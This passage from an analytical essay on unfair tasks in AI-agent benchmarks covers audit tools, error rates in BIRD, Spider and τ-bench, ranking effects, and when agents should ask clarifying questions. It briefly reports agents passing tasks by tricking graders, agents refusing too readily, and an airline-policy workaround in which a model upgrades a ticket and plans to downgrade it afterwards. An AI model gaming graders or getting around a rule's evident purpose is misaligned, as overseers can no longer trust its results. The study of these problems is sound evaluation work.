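The least controversial standard is whether the instruction states the requirement. If it doesn't, the requirement may come from professional knowledge or from the environment, as it did from the phone's settings in Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's AirPods scenario.

Auditors can disagree about how much an agent should have looked up and which professional assumptions it should have known. Opening a settings page takes one step, but reading years of a project's history to discover a naming habit is a lot to expect. For professional assumptions, the auditor has to decide which profession is relevant and how much experience to expect.

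The remaining standard is based on results. If most competent people would read the task carefully and still produce work that the grader rejects, the grader is probably enforcing a requirement they couldn't have known about. The auditor has to rule out difficulty as the cause, since most competent people would also fail a very hard task with clear instructions.

These standards can conflict. Suppose three of five analysts choose the accepted reading of a question and the other two choose a different one for good reasons. The task looks fair because most analysts pass, but the other two fail with a defensible reading.

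### Auto Benchmark Audit

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) combines all four standards in a rubric for an AI auditor. In its system, Auto Benchmark Audit, an agent first downloads a benchmark and records where each task keeps its instruction, files, tests and reference solution. An auditor agent then opens those files and looks for gaps between what the instruction says and what the tests require. For each fault, the auditor must cite the files that show it, explain how the fault could spoil a result, and suggest a repair. The main audit used Claude Opus 4.7 and cost about $0.60 per task.

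The rubric starts from the fact that an agent can't see the tests. Everything it needs must therefore be in the instruction, in the files it receives, or in standard knowledge of the field. The auditor should blame the agent if it misread or forgot a clear requirement, made a programming error, ran out of time because of a slow strategy, or failed to use a standard technique. It should blame the task if:

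- the necessary information isn't available anywhere
- the instruction points towards a solution that the tests reject
- the tests require function names or internal structure that the instruction never mentions
- two competent developers could reasonably disagree about the request, and the tests accept only one interpretation.

When a solution is unfinished, the auditor has to check whether the missing parts appear in the instruction or only in the tests, because the omission may not be the agent's fault.

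For doubtful cases, the auditor imagines giving the instruction to five competent developers who haven't seen the tests. If most of them would produce something that the tests reject, the task has a fault. The auditor then rates the fault on a three-point scale:

| Severity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0, none | The request is clear, even if the work is hard, or it is vague but any practitioner would know what to do |
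| 1, minor | A competent developer can reach the expected solution with deliberate work, such as reading documentation, but some will choose another reasonable interpretation and fail |
| 2, major | No amount of expertise makes up for what the instruction leaves out, or the tests check something different from the request |

The Terminal-Bench 2 task install-windows-3.11 has a major fault. The agent has to run an old version of Windows in QEMU, a program that imitates a computer, and let other programs send it keystrokes. QEMU has several ways to do this, but the test accepts only a control channel at the path `/tmp/qemu-monitor.sock`, which isn't in the instruction. A skilled administrator could follow the instruction fully and still have almost no chance of choosing that path.

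Question 985 would probably also count as major, since most analysts would return a name. Question 1175 is harder to rate because two tables have a diagnosis column, and analysts might split fairly evenly between them. The imagined panel might then have no majority against the grader, but the task would still be at fault under the rule about reasonable disagreement.

The panel's main weakness is that no real developers take part. A language model predicts what five developers would do, after reading the reference solution and the tests. Wang and colleagues warn the auditor not to excuse a gap just because the reference solution makes the intended reading obvious, but it is hard to ignore an answer after seeing it. They are also inconsistent about what the developers receive. Under the rubric, information in the task's files counts as available, but the explanation of the severity scale describes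 developers who get only the prompt. By that stricter standard, the AirPods scenario could count as faulty because it requires the agent to check the phone.

### What the audit found, and how often it was right

In static mode, the auditor reads only the task and its grading materials. In trajectory mode, it also reads records of agents' attempts and the output of the tests, which can expose faults that appear only when the task runs. Across eight benchmarks, the share of tasks in which the auditor found major issues was on average 8.5 percentage points higher in trajectory mode. Static mode gave the same rating to only about 53% of the issues that trajectory mode rated as major.

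Wang and colleagues ran static mode on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. They found major issues in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The share with major issues was 14.1% for coding, 20.6% for agent and tool-use tasks, and 42.2% for safety tests. These figures cover every kind of fault, including wrong answer keys. In one question about a painting, for example, the stored answer is that Fra Angelico made an *Annunciation* for a royal palace, but he made it for a convent.

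The number of faulty tasks an audit finds depends heavily on its threshold for a fault. Static mode found major issues in 21 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 4%. Aggarwal and Hu used a lower threshold, counting any task whose tests would reject some reasonable fix, and judged 23% overspecified. In SWE-bench Pro, static mode found major issues in 12% of tasks and only minor issues in another 19%. The total of 31% is close to OpenAI's estimate of about 30%, but OpenAI hasn't published its labels, so readers can't check whether the two audits flagged the same tasks.

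To test the auditor, Wang and colleagues compared its findings with three sets of known issues. In the table, precision is the share of findings that match a known issue, and recall is the share of known issues the auditor found. A strict match means one fix would resolve both the finding and the known issue. A partial match means the finding is in the right area but describes a different problem. The last three rows come from a separate check, in which human reviewers judged the findings directly.

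| Compared with | Strict precision | Precision with partial matches | Strict recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers' fixes to Terminal-Bench 2 | 58.3% | 70.8% | 66.7% |
| Experts' revisions to BixBench, a biology benchmark | 50.0% | 71.4% | 62.5% |
| Author-confirmed defects in ScienceAgentBench | 40.7% | 51.9% | 83.3% |
| Reviewers, 56 major findings from 12 benchmarks | 73% | 91% | – |
| Reviewers, 30 minor findings from 12 benchmarks | 63% | 83% | – |
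| Reviewers, 25 major trajectory-mode findings from SWE-bench Verified | 92% | 96% | – |

A finding that matches no known issue may still be correct, so a strict precision of 41% to 58% doesn't show that about half the findings were wrong. The Terminal-Bench 2 maintainers had fixed only some of the faulty tasks, so the 58.3% precision on that benchmark is a lower bound. The auditor also flagged 11 tasks that the maintainers hadn't changed. Reviewers checked the 11 findings on the seven of these tasks with major issues, and judged eight fully correct and one partly correct. The lists of known issues for the other two benchmarks may also be incomplete.

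The reviewers' higher figures have a different weakness, which is that it is easier to agree with a fault someone has already described than to find it independently. Reviewers did reject some findings. One task asks an agent to list sources for AI models and to prefer official ones. The auditor objected that the only accepted source for one model was a personal copy on GitHub, but the human reviewer disagreed. The checks suggest that most major findings identify a real problem, but the findings are not reliable enough for a maintainer to remove a task without checking it.

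Wang and colleagues also recalculated scores without the tasks that trajectory mode had flagged. Average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. These figures seem to come from removing tasks with minor issues as well as major ones. The 15 leading systems on SWE-bench Verified gained 11 to 13 percentage points when Wang and colleagues removed both kinds, but only 4 to 5 when they removed just the tasks with major issues.

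More than half of the gain for those systems therefore came from tasks that a competent developer could solve with some extra work, and supporters of inference would want to keep many of these. Scores can also rise simply because the removed tasks were harder. Wang and colleagues checked whether trajectory mode was just labelling failures as faults, and found that it also flagged tasks that agents had passed. This makes the findings more credible, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing unfairness.

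### BenchGuard and COBA

Other automatic auditors also look for mismatches between the parts of a task. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, which gives a language model the instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment and has it cross-check them in one structured pass. It found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's authors confirmed. In one task, the instruction asks for drugs in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures, but the grader searches for drug names such as "Foscarnet". Several rounds of human review had missed this. On 50 BixBench tasks, five models together found 83.3% of the issues that experts had identified, for less than $15 in total.

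When the instruction and the reference solution disagree and either could be at fault, BenchGuard attributes the error to the instruction by default, because reference solutions usually come from existing code and are more complete. This may be a sensible way to choose what to repair, but it doesn't show whether the agent made a mistake. In another ScienceAgentBench task, the instruction names one heart-recording file and the reference solution reads a different one. An agent that uses the named file has followed the instruction, whether the maintainers decide to change the instruction or the reference solution.

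The 2026 paper *AgentSuite* presents COBA, which combines fixed rules with review by a language model. COBA checks for mismatches among the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer or actions, and the scoring rules. Across widely used agent benchmarks, its findings closely matched those of expert reviewers. All three systems are good at finding contradictions between parts of a task, but they are weaker when the parts agree and the dispute is about what a competent person would have assumed.

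### When no agent passes a task

Instead of imagining developers, auditors could look at real results, since a task that every agent fails may be unfair. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on the production records of Terminal-Bench 3, which cover 639 scored tasks. For 125 of those tasks, no agent had passed honestly.

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues put these tasks through a series of checks and assigned each to the first category that fitted. In 14 tasks, the task author's reference solution failed. In eight others, technical breakdowns caused at least half of the failures. Agents could pass four more only by tricking the grader. For 78 tasks, the reference solution passed every recorded run, and the researchers call these "certified-unsolved candidates". They had too little evidence to classify the last 21.

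The tasks pipeline-tied-weights and iron-codex both have a pass rate of 0%, but only iron-codex provides any evidence about what agents can do. All 18 attempts at pipeline-tied-weights ended in technical breakdowns before the agent had done any substantial work. In iron-codex, agents worked at length and failed all 33 attempts, although the reference solution passed.

The 78 surviving tasks may still be unfair. A passing reference solution shows that the grader accepts one answer, but the grader may still reject other good ones. Question 985 would pass this check because the grader would be comparing the reference query's rows with themselves. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that 53 of the 78 tasks have only one recorded run of the reference solution.

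Pass rates can't identify ambiguity either. Among submissions that reviewers rejected from Terminal-Bench 3, the average pass rate was 17% for ambiguous or underspecified tasks, 18% for broken or unstable ones, and 10% for those with overly narrow graders or excessive difficulty. The first two rates are too similar to separate an unclear task from a broken one. The categories are rough because a language model assigned the reasons for rejection in a single pass.

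### Checking failed runs one at a time

An auditor can also start from individual failures. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs in which agents had used websites or desktop software and which five benchmarks had marked as failures. They counted a failure as genuine if the agent hadn't done the task and a human grader would also have rejected the result. Otherwise they labelled it a false negative, a broken task or unclear.

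| Benchmark | Failed runs | Acceptable work rejected | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

The auditors judged 23 of the 150 verdicts wrong, or 15.3%. With a sample this size, the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 22%, and the figures for single benchmarks are much less certain. Because the auditors looked only at failures, they have no estimate of how often these benchmarks pass bad work.

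Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, first judged every run separately. They disagreed on the verdict or the category of failure in 74 of the 150 runs. They agreed on the verdict in 92.7% of runs, so only about 11 of the disagreements were about whether the agent was at fault. The others were about why it had failed, for instance whether it had a bad plan or hadn't noticed that its clicks did nothing.

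Two groups of people then reviewed all 74 disputed runs and 30 others, and agreed on 85.6% of the verdicts. The human and model judges had the same evidence and written rules, but one group thought the benchmark was wrong in 20.2% of these runs, compared with 13.5% for the other group and for GPT-5.5, and 7.7% for Claude Sonnet. The judges would probably differ less on ordinary runs, because Dong and colleagues deliberately included every disputed one.

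Judges also need to see the screenshots the agent saw. Without them, GPT-5.5 changed its verdict or diagnosis on 12 runs and Claude Sonnet on 13. GPT-5.5 detected eight false negatives instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet detected six instead of ten. A judge that reads only the agent's actions and reasoning may therefore miss much of the good work that a grader has rejected.

### How few of the errors concern ambiguity

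Hardly any of these 23 errors seem to come from instructions with two readings. The broken tasks involved dead search engines, tests meant to block bots, and a request for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. In one WebArena false negative, the grader rejected the agent's correct list of the five posts that recommended a single book. In the OSWorld false negatives, the grader didn't recognise valid alternative solutions, which used a different method to reach the same result rather than a different reading of the request.

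Dong and colleagues don't label ambiguity separately, so the exact number is unknown. It could be at most 16, the number of false negatives, and none of the cases they describe depends on what the user meant. Some disputes over meaning may also be among the 18 genuine failures they attributed to agents violating the task's specification.

The Terminal-Bench 2 maintainers' fixes show a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues took 21 issues from these fixes and classed ten as faults in the instruction, but most of the ten are missing details or contradictions. One of the clearer cases of ambiguity is a task about splitting a neural network across several processors. The data arrives already divided, but the instruction doesn't specify this, and an agent that divides it again fails.

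Benchmark teams could therefore remove many wrong verdicts by testing their environments and accepting correct solutions they now reject, without having to settle how any task should be read. Ambiguous tasks cause fewer of the wrong verdicts but are harder to resolve, because rerunning a task doesn't show what its author meant.

### The airline ticket

A case from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 shows how hard this judgement can be. In the airline section of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark from the company Sierra, the agent talks to a simulated customer and must follow the airline's written policy. The policy prohibits changing flights on basic economy tickets but allows it on tickets in other classes. It also lets passengers change cabin class.

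When customers asked to change a basic economy flight, Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes combined these rules by upgrading the ticket and then changing the flight. In some plans it could also downgrade the ticket afterwards. In its reasoning, the model expressed sympathy for a customer who had to change travel times after a death in the family. In one run it concluded that upgrading first was allowed, writing, "This would be within policy!" The grader required a refusal and marked these runs as failures.

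The case for failing the agent is that it was working for the airline, and a competent employee would realise that a ban on changing basic economy flights has little effect if any customer can get around it in two steps. Downgrading the ticket afterwards makes this especially clear, because the customer ends up with the same cheap class of ticket on a different flight. An employer can't write a rule against every workaround, so an agent that follows only the literal wording is risky to employ. Supporters of inference would say this rule's purpose was easy to see.

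The case for passing the agent is that the policy permitted every step. Dong and colleagues argue that a grader should check exactly what the task states, and this task didn't prohibit an upgrade followed by a change. The upgrade also may not have defeated the rule's purpose. The customer paid the difference for a more flexible ticket, and selling flexibility at a higher price is a plausible reason for having a restricted fare. In the original τ-bench, customers could also cancel a basic economy ticket within 24 hours of booking, so the policy left them a way to get a new flight.

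The earlier version of the test contained many mistakes, which was another reason to be cautious about reading a purpose into the airline rules. *SABER* (2025) reports contradictory booking policies in τ-bench's airline tasks. Princeton's HAL, a project that compares agents, warns on its *Benchmark* page that 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems in their grading or specification, and it provides a version with only the other 26.

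Anthropic found that the behaviour disappeared once the policy explicitly ruled out every way to make a modification. This suggests that Claude Opus 4.5 was willing to follow the rule when it knew the rule's scope. It doesn't show whether the agent should have understood the scope without the explicit wording.

The two versions of the workaround probably deserve different verdicts. If the customer pays for the upgrade and keeps it, the agent has followed a defensible reading, and a grader that requires a refusal is too strict. If the agent plans from the start to restore the cheap fare, the upgrade serves only to avoid the ban, so it is fair to fail the agent. A real employee who was unsure could ask a supervisor. Airline staff who haven't seen the reference answers would be better judges of the first version than AI researchers, but no such review appears in the system card.

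Anthropic also made a corrected version of the airline section, and Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% on the original to 87.8% on the corrected version. The new version fixed several other problems in the tasks and grading, so the loopholes explain only part of the difference. Anthropic had an interest in the higher score, but it reported both figures, submitted its fixes to the benchmark's authors, and advised against using the original section to compare models. Sierra has since added users' fixes to the benchmark's existing domains.

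### Questions for one disputed failure

A reviewer with the full record of a failed run can ask these questions in order and stop at the first one that settles the verdict.

1. Could anyone have completed the task in the environment the agent received? Run the reference solution and check that the necessary files, tools and websites worked. If they didn't, discard the result.
2. Is the work correct on the reading that the agent followed? If it isn't, the agent made a mistake, however unclear the instruction.
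3. Does the instruction state the requirement that the agent missed? If it does, and nothing else in the task contradicts it, the agent made a mistake.
4. Would a careful worker have found the requirement in the environment? Count only places that such a worker would think to check.
5. Would most people in the field assume the requirement even if nobody mentioned it? Ask several who haven't seen the reference solution. If they split, treat the agent's reading as defensible when a substantial share of them chose it.
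6. Does the agent's reading defeat an obvious purpose or risk serious harm that nobody can undo? If so, fail the run even if the wording technically allowed it.
7. Was there someone the agent could ask? If not, pass any result that has survived the earlier questions. If there was, record separately whether the agent should have asked.
8. Do the reviewers still disagree? Leave the run out of the main score and publish the reasons on each side.

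## Whether unfair tasks change which agent ranks first

People who use a benchmark to choose an agent often care more about the ranking than the scores. They can safely trust the ranking only if the unfair tasks lower every agent's score by about the same amount. Some may trust it regardless, because every agent faces the same tasks.

### How equally good agents can get different scores

Suppose two agents each do 80% of tasks correctly on whichever reading they choose. On 30% of the tasks, the instruction has two fair readings and the grader accepts only one. Agent A picks the accepted reading 70% of the time, and agent B picks it 40% of the time. Let s be the share of tasks an agent does correctly, u the share with two readings, and m how often the agent picks the accepted one:

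score = s × (1 − u + u × m)

- Agent A: 0.80 × (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.70) = 72.8%
- Agent B: 0.80 × (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.40) = 65.6%

The agents are equally skilled, but A leads by 7.2 points. Both readings are equally fair, so this lead comes from habit or luck. B could be more skilled than A and still rank lower. If B did 85% of tasks correctly, it would score 69.7%, and it would need to do almost 89% correctly to tie with A.

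If both agents picked the accepted reading equally often, the unfair tasks would lower both scores by the same proportion and leave the ranking unchanged. If one agent picks it more often, the ranking could change, especially when the scores are close. An agent might tend to interpret tasks as their author does because it trained on similar examples.

### Errors in two text-to-SQL benchmarks

The January 2026 audit that examined the French Grand Prix question also tested whether faulty questions change rankings. Jin and Zhu first measured how common the faults were, using a reviewing agent they built on OpenAI's o3 model. The agent checks a question and its reference query step by step, running its own queries on the database. Two authors independently checked every question the agent flagged, and all four discussed any disagreements. They then looked for similar errors elsewhere in the same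 databases and added the errors an earlier audit of BIRD had found.

They found errors in 263 of 498 questions (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD's development set. In Spider 2.0-Snow, they checked the 121 questions with public reference queries and found errors in 76 (62.8%). One question can have several kinds of error, so the rows below add up to more than these totals.

| Fault | BIRD Mini-Dev (498) | Spider 2.0-Snow (121) |
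|---|---|---|
| Reference query doesn't follow the question's logic | 77 | 37 |
| Reference query misunderstands the data or its layout | 152 | 44 |
| Wrong or misapplied knowledge of the subject | 28 | 9 |
| Several readings, or an unclear output format | 78 | 18 |
| Any fault | 263 | 76 |

Ambiguity in this broad sense affected about 16% of the BIRD questions and 15% of the Spider questions. At least seven of the 18 Spider cases are closer to underspecification, because the agent had to remove quotation marks from its output and the question didn't mention this.

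Most of the faulty questions had a wrong reference answer. In one BIRD database, an event can have several budget entries, but the reference queries didn't add them up. Some Formula 1 queries left out drivers who finished a lap or more behind the winner, as if they hadn't finished the race.

The true error rates could be higher, since nobody closely reviewed every question the agent passed. But not every error changes a verdict, because a faulty query sometimes returns the right rows by accident.

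### What happened to the BIRD ranking

To measure the effect on rankings, Jin and Zhu drew 100 random questions from BIRD's full development set of 1,534 and corrected the 48 that had errors. They then ran 16 open-source agents from the BIRD leaderboard on the original and corrected versions. Ten of the agents used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about today's best agents.

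Scores changed by −7% to +31% in relative terms, and agents moved five places on average. MAC-SQL rose from 14th to 5th, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from 2nd to 11th. GSR fell nine places even though its score rose slightly, because most other agents gained more.

The rank correlation between the original and corrected results was only 0.32, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. Contextual-SQL ranked first on the original questions but seventh on the corrected ones.

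### How much of the change came from ambiguity

Jin and Zhu also scored the agents on a version in which people had corrected only the reference queries. This helps separate the effect of wrong reference queries from that of unclear questions.

| Agent | Original | Only reference queries corrected | Fully corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73% (1st) | 69% (13th) | 71% (7th) |
| GSR | 66% (4th) | 75% (joint 3rd) | 68% (joint 13th) |
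| GenaSQL | 64% (6th) | 75% (joint 3rd) | 81% (joint 1st) |
| CHESS | 62% (joint 7th) | 80% (1st) | 81% (joint 1st) |
| MAC-SQL | 58% (14th) | 70% (joint 10th) | 75% (5th) |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56% (joint 15th) | 58% (joint 15th) | 52% (16th) |
| Average of all 16 | 62.4% | 70.4% | 70.5% |

Wrong reference answers account for most of the change. Correcting them raised the average score by eight points and was enough to lower the rank correlation with the original order to about 0.4. The correction also accounts for 18 of the 19 points CHESS gained. The original grading often failed CHESS for correctly counting each item once, because the annotators had left out the SQL keyword that prevents double counting.

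The remaining corrections hardly changed the average, but they reordered the agents again. Eight agents gained and seven lost, and the rank correlation between the two corrected versions was 0.59. GSR, for example, dropped from joint third to joint 13th.

Ambiguity alone can't explain this second change. Jin and Zhu reworded 19 questions, but they also corrected 17 hints, some of which were wrong, and one description of the data. For six questions, they added records to the database so that wrong queries would no longer pass by accident. Language models can also give different answers on different runs, and each agent has only one reported score per version. The separate effect of ambiguity is therefore unknown, but it was probably smaller than the effect of wrong answers.

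There is some evidence that agents can share the annotators' habits. Contextual-SQL lost four points when only the reference queries changed, so some of its original passes must have matched faulty answers. SFT CodeS-15B, a model fine-tuned to write SQL, lost three passes at the same step, two of them because it had double-counted in the same way as the annotators. It may have learned such habits from fine-tuning, although two other fine-tuned agents scored higher after the full correction.

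### What 100 questions can establish

Each question in the sample is worth one percentage point, and 11 of the 16 original scores were between 56% and 64%, so a few questions could move an agent several places. An agent that scores 62% on 100 random questions could plausibly score anywhere from about 52% to 71% on the full set. With only 16 agents, the measured correlation of 0.32 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.7.

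The sample is still good evidence that the corrections mattered. On the uncorrected questions, the ranking in the sample correlated at 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so choosing 100 questions hadn't changed the ranking much. CHESS gained 19 points when the same questions were corrected, too much to attribute to chance, and it came first or joint first on every corrected version.

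But 100 questions are too few to establish how the 16 agents would rank on a fully corrected BIRD. GenaSQL and CHESS tied at 81%, and Alpha-SQL was three questions behind, so any of the three could be the best.

### The airline tasks in τ-bench

Corrections changed one ranking of customer-service agents much less. Princeton's HAL publishes results for 13 agents on all 50 airline tasks in τ-bench and on a cleaned set of 26. The list of faulty tasks comes from *SABER*, in which a team at Amazon checked the reference solutions against the airline's written policy. In one task, the reference solution gives a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither, so an agent that followed the policy would fail the task.

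| | All 50 tasks | 26 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 58.8% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 51.6% | 67.7% |
| Lowest score | 21.3% | 32.1% |

Every agent's score rose, but the order appears to have changed little. Three pairs of agents ranked next to each other seem to have swapped places, including the top two, which had been 0.4 points apart on the full set. With five runs of each task, that gap is one run out of 250.

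The formula from the two-agent example suggests why the order stayed the same. If the reference solution contradicts the policy, nearly every agent that follows the policy fails, so m is low for all of them. The scores on Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page imply that this model passed only about a third of the faulty tasks. The agents also differed in skill much more than the BIRD agents did, so small differences in luck were less likely to change their order. Similarly, the leading systems on SWE-bench Verified all gained about the same amount when Wang and colleagues removed flagged tasks.

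The Amazon team corrected tasks rather than only deleting them, and released the result as τ-Bench Verified. They added detail to the 31 of 50 airline instructions that they judged to need it, and corrected the wrong reference solutions. For some tasks, they also accepted more than one outcome, such as a booking with either no checked bags or three. They report scores for three models from 2025, averaged over three runs. The scores shown here are from runs without the safeguard that the paper proposes.

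| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium) | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

On the airline tasks, GPT-5 moved from last to first. This doesn't contradict Princeton's results. The three models began within six points of each other, or three tasks out of 50, so the original order was weak evidence of which model was better. The Amazon team also gave the agents new information instead of only removing faulty tasks, and GPT-5 may have made better use of it. On the retail tasks, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 also swapped places, but they were less than a point apart after the corrections.

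### Two audits of the same 50 tasks

A corrected ranking depends on who decided which tasks were faulty. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, also audited the airline tasks and learned of the Amazon audit only after they had finished. They found faults in 25 tasks. Nine had reference solutions that broke the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, tools or grading. In three of the ambiguous tasks, the simulated customer did not follow its script, for instance by cancelling a flight instead of asking for a certificate.

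The two audits agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, finding faults in 20 and clearing 21. Only one audit found faults in each of the other nine. Princeton's clean set uses the Amazon list, so it still contains five tasks that Kirgis and colleagues consider faulty. An agent that failed only those five would score 81% on the clean set. Princeton's *GPT-5.5* page gives that newer model 79.5%, but it isn't possible to tell from the total alone whether the model failed mostly disputed tasks or sound ones.

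Kirgis and colleagues also measured how often agents passed a task on all five attempts. When they removed the faulty tasks, the average for 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Guessing between two readings sharply lowers this score. An agent that picks the accepted reading half the time and makes no other mistakes passes all five attempts only about 3% of the time.

Unfair verdicts can also distort other measures. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked agents how confident they were in their work. The agents' confidence matched their results much better on the clean tasks than on the full set, where a wrong answer key could make a rightly confident agent look overconfident.

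### What a leaderboard should publish

A leaderboard should list every disputed task, with the type of fault and the reasons on each side, so that readers could decide which tasks to count. Someone who wants to test inference might keep a task with a vague instruction that most professionals would understand, but nobody has a good reason to keep one whose reference solution breaks the stated policy. Kirgis and colleagues propose a public registry of known problems for each benchmark, since the findings are now scattered across papers, blog posts and social media.

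The way auditors search for disputed tasks can favour some agents. Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that almost every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed relatively often. This finds faults efficiently, but it gives the most scrutiny to tasks that lower leading agents' scores. It would also miss tasks that are too easy to pass. *Veritas* (2026) reports that 23 airline tasks in τ²-bench still give full marks to an agent that does nothing, which helps agents that refuse too readily. Auditors should check passes as well as failures, and settle the list of disputed tasks before they see how it changes the ranking.

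A leaderboard should also show each agent's score with and without the disputed tasks, as Ganhotra proposed for coding benchmarks. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* comes close, since it uses the clean airline tasks for its main results, links to the full set, and explains corrections to its methods. If two agents swap places when the disputed tasks are removed, the leaderboard shouldn't present either as the clear winner.

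Corrected versions need checking too. Spider 2.0-Snow reworded 71 of the 121 questions that Jin and Zhu later examined, but the share with errors fell only from 66.1% to 62.8%. The rewording added errors to six questions. One now asks for the percentage of motorcyclist deaths but gives a formula that divides deaths by collisions, which could produce a figure above 100%.

Every score needs an interval, the range of true scores consistent with the result. Removing unfair tasks makes a benchmark fairer but its scores less precise. For GPT-5.2 (xhigh), a cautious 95% interval is about 14 points either way on all 50 airline tasks and 18 points on the 26 clean ones. Running each task five times reduces the effect of luck within a task, but not the uncertainty from having so few tasks.

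Comparing two agents also requires a margin of error for the difference between their scores, and this margin depends on how often one agent passes a task that the other fails. Suppose one agent passes 73 of 100 tasks and another passes 62. If the first alone passes 16 tasks and the second alone passes 5, the lead of 11 points has a margin of about 9 points, so the first agent is probably better. If the first alone passes 31 and the second alone passes 20, the lead is the same but the margin is about 14 points, so the second agent could be better. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the leaderboard publishes each agent's result on every task.

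## When a clarifying question is worth its cost

If agents could ask what a user meant, fewer scores would depend on lucky guesses. But every question takes some of the user's time and may delay the work. An agent should ask only when it expects the answer to improve the result enough to justify the time and possible delay. Decision theorists call this expected improvement the value of information.

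### The rule for asking

Let a correct result be worth 1, and assume for now that the agent does the work correctly once it has the right reading. The decision then depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that the agent's best guess matches the intended reading
- r, the chance of success after asking
- c, the cost of the question, including the user's time and the delay
- w, the extra loss from acting on a wrong reading, on top of not getting the result.

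The expected values of the two options are:

- act now: p − (1 − p)w
- ask first: r − (1 − r)w − c

Asking is better when its value is higher, which simplifies to:

(r − p)(1 + w) > c

Suppose the answer always reveals the intended reading, so r = 1, and asking subtracts a tenth of the value of a correct result, so c = 0.1. If a wrong guess only wastes the attempt (w = 0), the agent should ask when p is below 0.9. If a wrong guess also does harm equal to the value of a correct result (w = 1), it should ask when p is below 0.95. With w = 9, the threshold rises to 0.99.

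In question 985, the French Grand Prix example, the agent could return both the driver's name and ID. An unwanted column would barely inconvenience the user, so a question about the format is hard to justify. But if the agent emails the wrong one of two people called Alex, it can't take the email back. If that mistake would do four times as much harm as a correct email does good, an agent that is 95% sure which Alex the user means should still ask.

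By the same rule, a question is pointless if the user doesn't know the answer either, because r is then no higher than p. A less skilled agent also gains less from asking. If it fails half its tasks even on the right reading, its threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.8 when w = 0.

### Why less uncertainty can leave the result unchanged

Agents could use a simpler rule and ask until they are fairly sure what the user wants. This can lead to unnecessary questions, because some uncertainty doesn't affect the result.

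Suppose an agent preparing a sales report doesn't know which of two customer lists to use or which of four shades of blue the user wants for the headings, and considers the options equally likely in each case. Guessing the list would ruin the report half the time, so asking about it is worth half the report's value. Asking about the colour would remove more uncertainty, since it narrows four options to one instead of two to one, but it is worth nothing if the user would accept any blue.

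A question has value only if at least one possible answer would change what the agent does for the better. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, present a system called REVOIR that estimates this value before it decides. When it answers questions, a language model carries out these steps:

1. It lists five things the user might mean and weights each one by how well it fits the conversation.
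2. It drafts an answer and scores the draft against each possible meaning. The weighted average, less the cost of reading the answer, is the value of acting now.
3. It drafts five questions. For each one, it simulates the user's reply under every possible meaning, updates the weights, drafts a new answer and scores that.
4. It subtracts the cost of reading the question and writing the reply. If the best question still has a higher value than acting now, it asks that question.

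The user sets word limits, and a message is penalized only if it exceeds its limit. The penalty rises with length until, at twice the limit, it equals the value of a perfect answer.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a version that valued only lower uncertainty. They used CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous general-knowledge questions, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model. REVOIR reached its best score, 0.55 out of 1, with 5.6 questions per conversation. The other version asked up to nine and stayed below 0.54, so the extra questions didn't help. The difference in scores is small, but there was little room for improvement, since the same model scored only 0.62 when given the correct answer to rephrase.

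REVOIR was also tested on ADAPT, in which an assistant cooks in a simulated home for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had other users' preferences as examples. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about six points higher than an agent that always asked. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005, too small to explain why REVOIR asked so few. It must have estimated that most further questions would hardly improve the meal.

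These results come from simulated users and mostly older models. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question whose answer helps only in combination with another. But such a method may still be useful with a stronger reasoning model. When GPT-5.4-mini had to decide whether to ask, it asked very few questions at any reasoning effort above "low". Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think it used the extra reasoning to work out its answer rather than to decide whether to ask.

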